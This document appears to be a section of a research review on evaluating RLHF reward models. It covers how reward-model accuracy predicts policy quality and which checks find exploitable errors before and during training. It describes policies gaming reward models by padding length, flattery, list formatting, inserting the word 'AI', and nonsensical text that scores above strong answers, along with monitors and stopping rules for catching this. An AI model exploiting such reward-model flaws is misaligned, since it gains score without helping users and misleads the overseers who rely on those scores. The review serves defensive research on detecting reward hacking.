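Most work from the last twelve months is about AI judges. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained two kinds of judge for short stories. "Thinking" judges reason in writing before they choose, and "Answer-Only" judges just name the better story. They used both kinds to train policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of answers and the judge picks the winner of each pair. The reference was a larger judge that agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of held-out story pairs.

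Thinking judges were more accurate than Answer-Only judges at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained with Answer-Only judges reached a higher peak rating under the reference. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the Answer-Only judge peaked at 961 and the one trained with the Thinking judge peaked at 803. By step 460, the latter had fallen to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained with an untuned Thinking judge, even though the untuned judge matched only 60.0% of the reference's labels and the tuned one matched 83.2%. Some Thinking judges taken from partway through training also produced better policies than the more accurate finished versions.

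The cause is uncertain. The two kinds of judge also differed in training, with GRPO for Thinking and ordinary supervised training for Answer-Only. The reference judge is a supervised Answer-Only model, so it may score responses similarly to the judges that did well. A smaller follow-up with a different reference was inconclusive overall.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones, as scored by separate high-accuracy reward models. This seems to contradict Wen and colleagues, whose more accurate reward models usually produced better policies. The results likely differ because Wen and colleagues changed only the number of wrong labels. When accuracy rises because of longer training or a different method, other properties of the reward model also change, such as how far apart its scores are, and some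 of these changes may affect the policy more than the gain in accuracy does.

*R-Align* (2026) compared AI judges on three benchmarks and found correlations of 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22 between a judge's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it. On one benchmark, HelpSteer3, all the judges were between 73% and 76% accurate. A stricter score that also depends on the judges' stated reasons had a correlation of 0.95 with policy performance on that benchmark. A judge can pick the right answer because it is longer, and checking the reasons would catch some of those cases. The method doesn't apply to ordinary reward models, which give no reasons.

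*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a reasoning model against reward models of several sizes. RewardBench scores generally tracked the reward models' quality, but a higher-scoring model did not necessarily produce a better policy. How easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy earned reward by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter one, answer length stayed much more stable and accuracy on a maths competition was about 3% higher.

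### Why the correlations differ

The experiments differ in several ways, and nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so any explanation of their conflicting results is partly inference.

The training method is the best-supported factor, because two of the studies compared methods directly and both found that accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results. Best-of-n picks from the initial policy's answers, so an accuracy test on similar answers stays relevant, whereas PPO changes the answers during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a toy problem in which each "answer" is a point on a plane. The reward model ranked the initial policy's points accurately, but its accuracy on the current policy's points fell quickly during training, and the true reward rose and then declined. The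 high correlation in Frick and colleagues' study fits this explanation, since their version of DPO trained only on answers from the initial policy. They warn that methods such as PPO may have different requirements.

The correlation also depends on how widely the reward models vary in accuracy. Suppose policy quality rises steadily with accuracy, with the same scatter everywhere, and the correlation is 0.87 across a broad set of reward models. Among reward models with a quarter of that spread in accuracy, it would be about 0.40. The 13 reward models in Shang and colleagues' study had accuracies between 77.8% and 86.4% on UltraFeedback, measured on 500 prompts, so sampling error alone could change their order. The resulting policies were often close in quality too. For Qwen, 11 of the 13 reward models gave gains within 7% of one another, much like the plateau in the PPO runs with Tulu. With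 13 reward models, a rank correlation of 0.34 has a confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.75, which overlaps the interval for the correlation of 0.77 from human votes.

On RewardBench 2, however, the same reward models score from 30.6 to 84.1, so a narrow range cannot explain the mostly negative correlations there. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has the highest score, was among the four worst choices for every policy.

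Part of the reason may be the reference reward. ArmoRM has its own preferences, and a reward model that shares them will appear to train better policies. When Shang and colleagues instead made the top Skywork model the reference for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, training against a smaller model from the same family, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B, gave a larger gain than training against GRM-Llama3.2-3B, which had been the best choice under ArmoRM. However, they found similar overall trends when a GPT model judged the policies, so ArmoRM's preferences are probably not the full explanation. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the reference and the reward models were nearly identical except for their label errors, which probably made accuracy look more predictive than it would be against human judgment.

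The choice of statistic can also make a benchmark look better. Ma and colleagues' personalised benchmark had weak rank correlations, but they also report values of 0.92 and 0.93 for NDCG, a measure that gives more weight to the top of a ranking. The two older test sets had NDCG values of about 0.66 to 0.70 even though their rank correlations were near zero, so a high NDCG is much less impressive than a correlation of the same size.

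Finally, the test prompts may not match the training prompts. For three of the four policies in the table above, the correlation is clearly lower when accuracy is measured on RewardBench 2 prompts instead of UltraFeedback prompts. When Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a growing share of the test prompts, the rank correlation between accuracy and PPO results fell steadily. Matching prompts by topic worked for best-of-n, where accuracy on maths had a correlation of 0.61 with results on maths and accuracy on every other category had a correlation of 0.35 or less. With PPO, accuracy on maths was the worst of the five predictors of results on maths, with a correlation of 0.15. This may be because training on one kind of prompt also changes the policy's answers to others.

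The evidence about matching the reward model's origin to the policy's is less consistent. In Shang and colleagues' data, the Qwen policy gained 2.20 to 2.21 from reward models built on Qwen and 2.11 to 2.26 from those built on Llama, so a shared origin made no apparent difference. They rescaled every reward model's scores to the same mean and spread in each batch, which may have removed one cause of problems from mismatched origins. They also measured a reference reward, while Malik and colleagues tested specific skills, which a mismatch might harm more.

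A team can make its accuracy test somewhat more predictive. Wen and colleagues found that comparing very good answers with middling ones was most informative for PPO, because PPO moves the policy toward high-scoring answers. For best-of-n, comparing middling answers with poor ones was more informative. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO, which is within the variation between their samples. For a fixed total number of answers, adding answers per prompt generally helped more than adding prompts. When they instead fixed the number of pairwise judgments annotators would have to make, this held only for best-of-n. Calibration error had almost no relation to the policies' results, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

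## Which checks find exploitable errors before and during training?

A test set of existing comparisons contains few of the answers a trained policy will write. A team can produce such answers by sampling many from the policy, editing existing ones or training a small policy to score highly on the reward model. The team can then compare the reward model's scores with human judgments of the same answers.

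### Fresh comparisons from the policy

The most direct check is to have annotators label answers from the policy that the team is about to train. For example, the policy generates 16 answers to each of 300 held-out prompts, and the reward model scores them. Annotators then make two comparisons per prompt without seeing the scores, one between two random answers and one between the highest-scoring answer and a random one. The first measures how well the reward model ranks answers at the start of training, and the second measures how often annotators prefer the answer it scored highest.

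Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, paid crowdworkers $1 to judge each comparison and write a short reason. At that rate, two labels for each of the 600 comparisons would cost about $1,200, and specialists would cost more.

Anthropic ran a version of this check in 2022. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's final reward model was 74% accurate on answers from early models, 70% on answers chosen by rejection sampling, and 67% on answers from policies that had already trained against a reward model. Accuracy can also fall because better answers are harder for people to rank, so a team running this check needs to measure annotators' agreement on the same pairs. If accuracy falls by seven points but agreement doesn't fall, the reward model probably has trouble with the policy's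 answers.

Fresh labels miss flaws that the policy rarely shows before training, and they repeat the annotators' mistakes. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, although Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful. A fact-checker should therefore check some of the preferred answers.

A comparison also doesn't show whether the preferred answer is any good. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) let annotators reject every answer and train the reward model on those rejections too. An answer's score is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator picks it over rejecting everything, so a positive score means "acceptable". A team with an ordinary reward model can still add a "reject all" button to its test and count how often annotators use it.

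### Best-of-n curves

The next check is to select harder and see whether people still like the winners. The policy writes 256 answers to each of 400 prompts. The best of the first four gives the winner for n = 4, the best of the first 16 gives the winner for n = 16, and so on, so one set of samples is enough. Annotators compare each winner with another random answer to the same prompt, without knowing n, and mark any winner they find unacceptable. The results might look like this (the score is in standard deviations above the policy's average):

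| n | KL divergence | Average score of the winner | Human win rate against a random answer | Unacceptable winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0 | 50% | 8% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 60% | 6% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.8 | 66% | 6% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.4 | 64% | 10% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.8 | 57% | 17% |

The score keeps rising as n grows, but the human win rate peaks around n = 16. Independent Gaussian noise would not cause such a fall, so some of the highest-scoring answers are probably of a kind that people dislike. Each win rate has a margin of about ±5 points, so the drop from 66% to 64% could easily be chance, but the drop to 57% probably isn't. The winners at n = 256 still beat random answers, so a team that tested only that value would have counted it as a success. Comparing the winners at n = 16 and n = 256 directly would be a more sensitive test. Someone should also read the high-scoring answers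 that annotators rejected and look for what they have in common.

Rho and Lee found a similar problem in their experiments, where the number of selected answers that failed a minimum quality standard more than doubled as n rose from 1 to 32.

The curve above needs 1,600 human judgments and about 100,000 sampled answers. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that generating and scoring 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 hours on A100 processors with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. At that rate, 100,000 answers take about six hours, though current policies are often far larger.

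A curve that keeps rising is reassuring for best-of-n up to the largest n tested, but only weakly reassuring for PPO, because PPO can move much further from the initial policy.

### Edited answers

If the curve falls, the team can use pairs of answers edited to isolate one trait to find out which trait the reward model overrates. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the trait, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites because a comparison with the original would also include any other changes the language model makes when rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

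Without the human judgments, the tested reward models would have seemed severely biased toward lists, because they preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs. But people liked the lists too, and the models contradicted the human majority in only about 15% of those pairs. They contradicted it in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, and in 39.4% of pairs across all five traits.

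Some of those conflicts are noise, since three votes can easily go either way on a close pair. The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, yet disagreed with the majority on about 40% of individual pairs. The difference between how often the model and people choose a version is more informative about exploitation than their disagreement on individual pairs. If a reward model picks the padded version 80% of the time and people pick it 40% of the time, a policy can increase its reward by padding. AI judges showed a large difference for flattery, preferring the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The team should also record the average change in score, because policy-gradient training responds to the size of that change.

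Checking one trait takes 300 human judgments, which cost about $300 at the crowdworkers' pay rate. With 100 pairs, the human rate has a margin of about ±10 points, so detecting smaller biases takes more pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also fine-tuned reward models on comparisons whose rejected answers had an exaggerated trait. The average gap between the models' rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, but accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, so a team tracking only accuracy would have missed both the bias and its reduction. But conflicts over flattery rose slightly, from 40.6% to 44.4%, so it makes sense to repeat the tests for every trait after repairing one.

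These tests used single questions in English and covered only traits that someone had thought of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates part of the search for other traits. It started from 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B, proposed reasons for the scores, and kept those supported by tests on edited answers. Six candidates remained, including polished or prestigious language and uncertainty expressed in numbers, which few teams would think to test. The candidates still need to be checked against human judgments, because people may like some of the same traits.

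### Rewritten answers

Another test is to change both answers in ways that shouldn't affect which is better, then count how often the reward model reverses its ranking. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such transformations to RewardBench, including paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks. One exposed a fault in RewardBench's maths comparisons, where every correct answer gave the result in a box and every wrong answer gave it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced accuracy from over 95% to 73% in one case. The most accurate of the seven ordinary reward models tested lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

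They then trained a reward model with an extra penalty whenever an answer and its paraphrase got different scores. On ordinary chat comparisons, it was less accurate than a standard model:

| Reward model | Original chat comparisons | Transformed chat comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| With the paraphrase penalty | 90.5% | 82.6% |

A team using the first column would choose the standard model. But when Wu and colleagues used both models for best-of-64 sampling, and for fine-tuning on the selected answers, an AI judge consistently preferred the answers obtained with the penalized model, in up to 59% of cases. On safety comparisons, however, the standard model stayed ahead even after the transformations.

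The original labels still apply after rewriting, so the main human work is to check a sample of the reversed pairs, since a paraphrase can change the meaning. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. The test misses any bias that rewriting leaves unchanged. For example, a reward model that always prefers the longer answer passes if that answer is still longer after rewriting. I would not weigh all 28 transformations equally, because a policy can easily learn a new format but will seldom fill its answers with typos.

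### Searching for bad answers with high scores

A search looks for any answer that gets a high score, whereas the checks so far start from reasonable answers. The easiest way to search is to sort the 100,000 answers from the best-of-n test by score and read the top hundred. It takes more work to train a small policy briefly, with little or no KL penalty, and read its answers. People can also deliberately write bad answers, such as a confident reply with an invented source, and check their scores.

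Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, ran an automated search against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which they describe as first on RewardBench 2. Two versions of the search found nonsensical text that scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt in 97.6% and 100% of cases, with average scores of 33.6 and 43.8 respectively, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5. Random text averaged −3.4, so a test with random text would have missed this error.

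The result proves that such answers exist, but not that an ordinary policy would find them. The search had no KL penalty and was not limited to readable language, whereas a policy normally starts from readable answers and is penalized for moving away from them. An earlier search, by Kwa and colleagues, found nothing that a policy could exploit at a small KL divergence. Readable exploits are more urgent because a policy may already be close to them. An unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety, since a longer or different one might succeed.

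### Watching the policy during training

Some errors appear only after the policy has changed, so the team has to keep collecting human judgments during training. At set intervals, the team saves a snapshot of the policy and uses it to answer the same held-out prompts. Annotators compare these answers with those from the initial policy and from the best snapshot so far. The team plots the human win rate and the reward model's score against KL divergence.

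The team can put both on one scale by converting score differences into predicted win rates with the Bradley–Terry formula. If the score has risen by 1.5 at one snapshot and 2.6 at a later one, the predicted win rates against the initial policy are about 82% and 93%. If the human win rates are 71% and 62%, the policy got worse between the snapshots while its score improved, and the team should go back to the earlier one.

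A gap between the improvement a reward model predicts and the improvement people see is less alarming than a fall in human preference. In 2022, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare model snapshots and found that the reward model greatly overestimated the improvement. Much of the gap arose because the reward model had scored replies to existing conversations, while the crowdworkers held new ones. The reward model should therefore score the same answers that the annotators judge. Score differences also may not add up, so if A beats B by 2 points and B beats C by 2, people may prefer A to C less often than a difference of 4 implies.

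Each check of 400 comparisons costs about $400 at the crowdworkers' rate and has a margin of error of about ±5 points. A check can miss a slow decline or harm confined to a few prompts, so the team needs cheaper signals between checks.

One check is to compare the policy's scores with the range of scores in the reward model's training data, separately for each type of prompt. In an early Anthropic run, harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of that range, while helpfulness scores were still well inside it. Policies from that period recommended therapy or professional help in response to almost any sensitive remark. The comparison takes almost no extra work, but it misses exploits that receive ordinary scores.

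Meta also tracks superficial traits. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team monitored emojis, list formatting, length and stock phrases such as "I feel like" in both the preference data and the policy's answers after each training stage. A sudden rise in a trait can reveal an exploit before annotators see the answers, but only if the team is monitoring that trait.

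The same report gives a rare example of a stopping rule from a deployed product. Before each release, Meta measured how often the reward model preferred the new version's answers to the previous version's. Successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65%. Version 12 scored 70.7% on prompts from users but 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. In a week-long A/B test, it left the breadth of user engagement almost unchanged and lowered its depth by 2.9%. Meta then set a limit of 65%, with 60% as the target, and the next three versions did better. The limit is based on one failure among eight releases, and engagement is a poor measure of quality. A gap between scores on the two groups of prompts is probably a more useful warning sign for other projects than the 65% limit.

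### A second reward model as judge

Human checks are too slow to run at every step, but another reward model can score every batch. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained policies against the first reward model and used the second only to evaluate the results. They made the two models' scores comparable by subtracting each model's average score on the same several thousand held-out samples.

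The two scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model gave the policy higher scores than the second did. Some gap is expected, and the policy may still be improving while the second score rises. If the second score levels off or falls while the first keeps rising, the team should pause and ask annotators.

The method requires training a second reward model, and each model gets only half the training data. Halving the number of comparisons lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, according to a formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness data, but another dataset followed a different pattern.

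Bai and colleagues warn that the two reward models may fail in the same way. If annotators favoured long answers, both halves of the data contain that preference, and both scores will rise as the policy pads its answers. Meta's second reward model has a similar weakness. It takes two answers together as input and is used only for evaluation, but it shares its starting model and preference data with the reward model that guides training.

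A judge trained on different data is more independent of the reward model. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested a reward model on 1,000 prompts, each with two similar answers, only one of which contained the word "AI". The reward model scored the answer with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time, while four outside reward models more often scored the other answer higher. Checking against these outside models would have revealed the exploit, though they may share other biases with the reward model, such as favoring longer answers.

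### Disagreement among several reward models

A team with several reward models can also measure how much the models' scores for the same answer differ. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

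In best-of-n tests with 25% of the training labels reversed, using the average score still led to over-optimisation, while using the lowest score or penalising disagreement did not. With PPO, these two methods reduced over-optimisation but ended it only when the researchers added a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final quality. So disagreement gives information about errors, at least in small models judged by a larger reward model.

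The spread between the reward models' scores reveals only the errors that differ between the models. Suppose each score contains a shared error with a standard deviation of 1 and an individual error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The total error variance is 1.25, but the spread reflects only the 0.25 from individual errors, a fifth of the total. If all five models add 0.8 points for padding, the spread does not reveal that error.

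In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three small output layers on one shared language model and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. This worked about as well as three full reward models in their PPO runs and took less memory. However, they cite earlier findings that disagreement between such output layers is only weakly related to actual error, and that ensembles work better when their members were pretrained separately.

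High or rising disagreement is therefore a good reason to send answers to annotators, but low disagreement doesn't justify skipping the human checks.

### An order of work

It makes sense to run the cheap tests first, because a repaired reward model will need fresh labels and a new best-of-n curve anyway. The team should write down each decision before it sees the results. Otherwise, after weeks of work, almost any result can seem good enough to continue. These are possible rules for the audit's team:

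| Order | Check | Decision fixed beforehand | Basis for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewritten answers | repair the reward model if a change of format lowers accuracy by more than 10 points | judgment |
| 2 | Edited answers | repair it if it picks the edited version at least 15 points more often than people do | judgment, given a margin of ±10 points |
| 3 | Fresh comparisons | add training data from the policy if accuracy falls at least 5 points more than agreement | judgment |
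| 4 | Best-of-n curve | investigate if the human win rate falls from its peak by more than the margin of error | experiments support the warning sign; the margin is statistical |
| 5 | Search for bad answers | repair the reward model if a readable exploit works on many prompts | judgment |
| 6 | Second reward model, every batch | pause if its score falls while the first one's rises | experiments support the warning sign, but not a fixed number of steps |
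| 7 | Reward model's preference for the new version over the last | pause above 65% | one product, with one failure |
| 8 | Human win rate against the best snapshot | return to that snapshot if the whole confidence interval is below 50% | statistical convention |

Slice accuracy belongs with the first two checks. Harm-aware accuracy can be calculated once the policy has written answers for the third check. The table doesn't include a limit on KL divergence because the over-optimisation experiments did not establish one that works in general.

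When a run stops, the policy's latest answers are useful for retraining the reward model. Roughly every week, Anthropic collected comparisons from its newest policies, retrained the reward model and started again. To test this, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings, using reward models trained on equally large sets of comparisons. One set had about 44,000 comparisons, mostly from early models, while the other had about 15,000 each from early models, rejection sampling and newly trained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed set.
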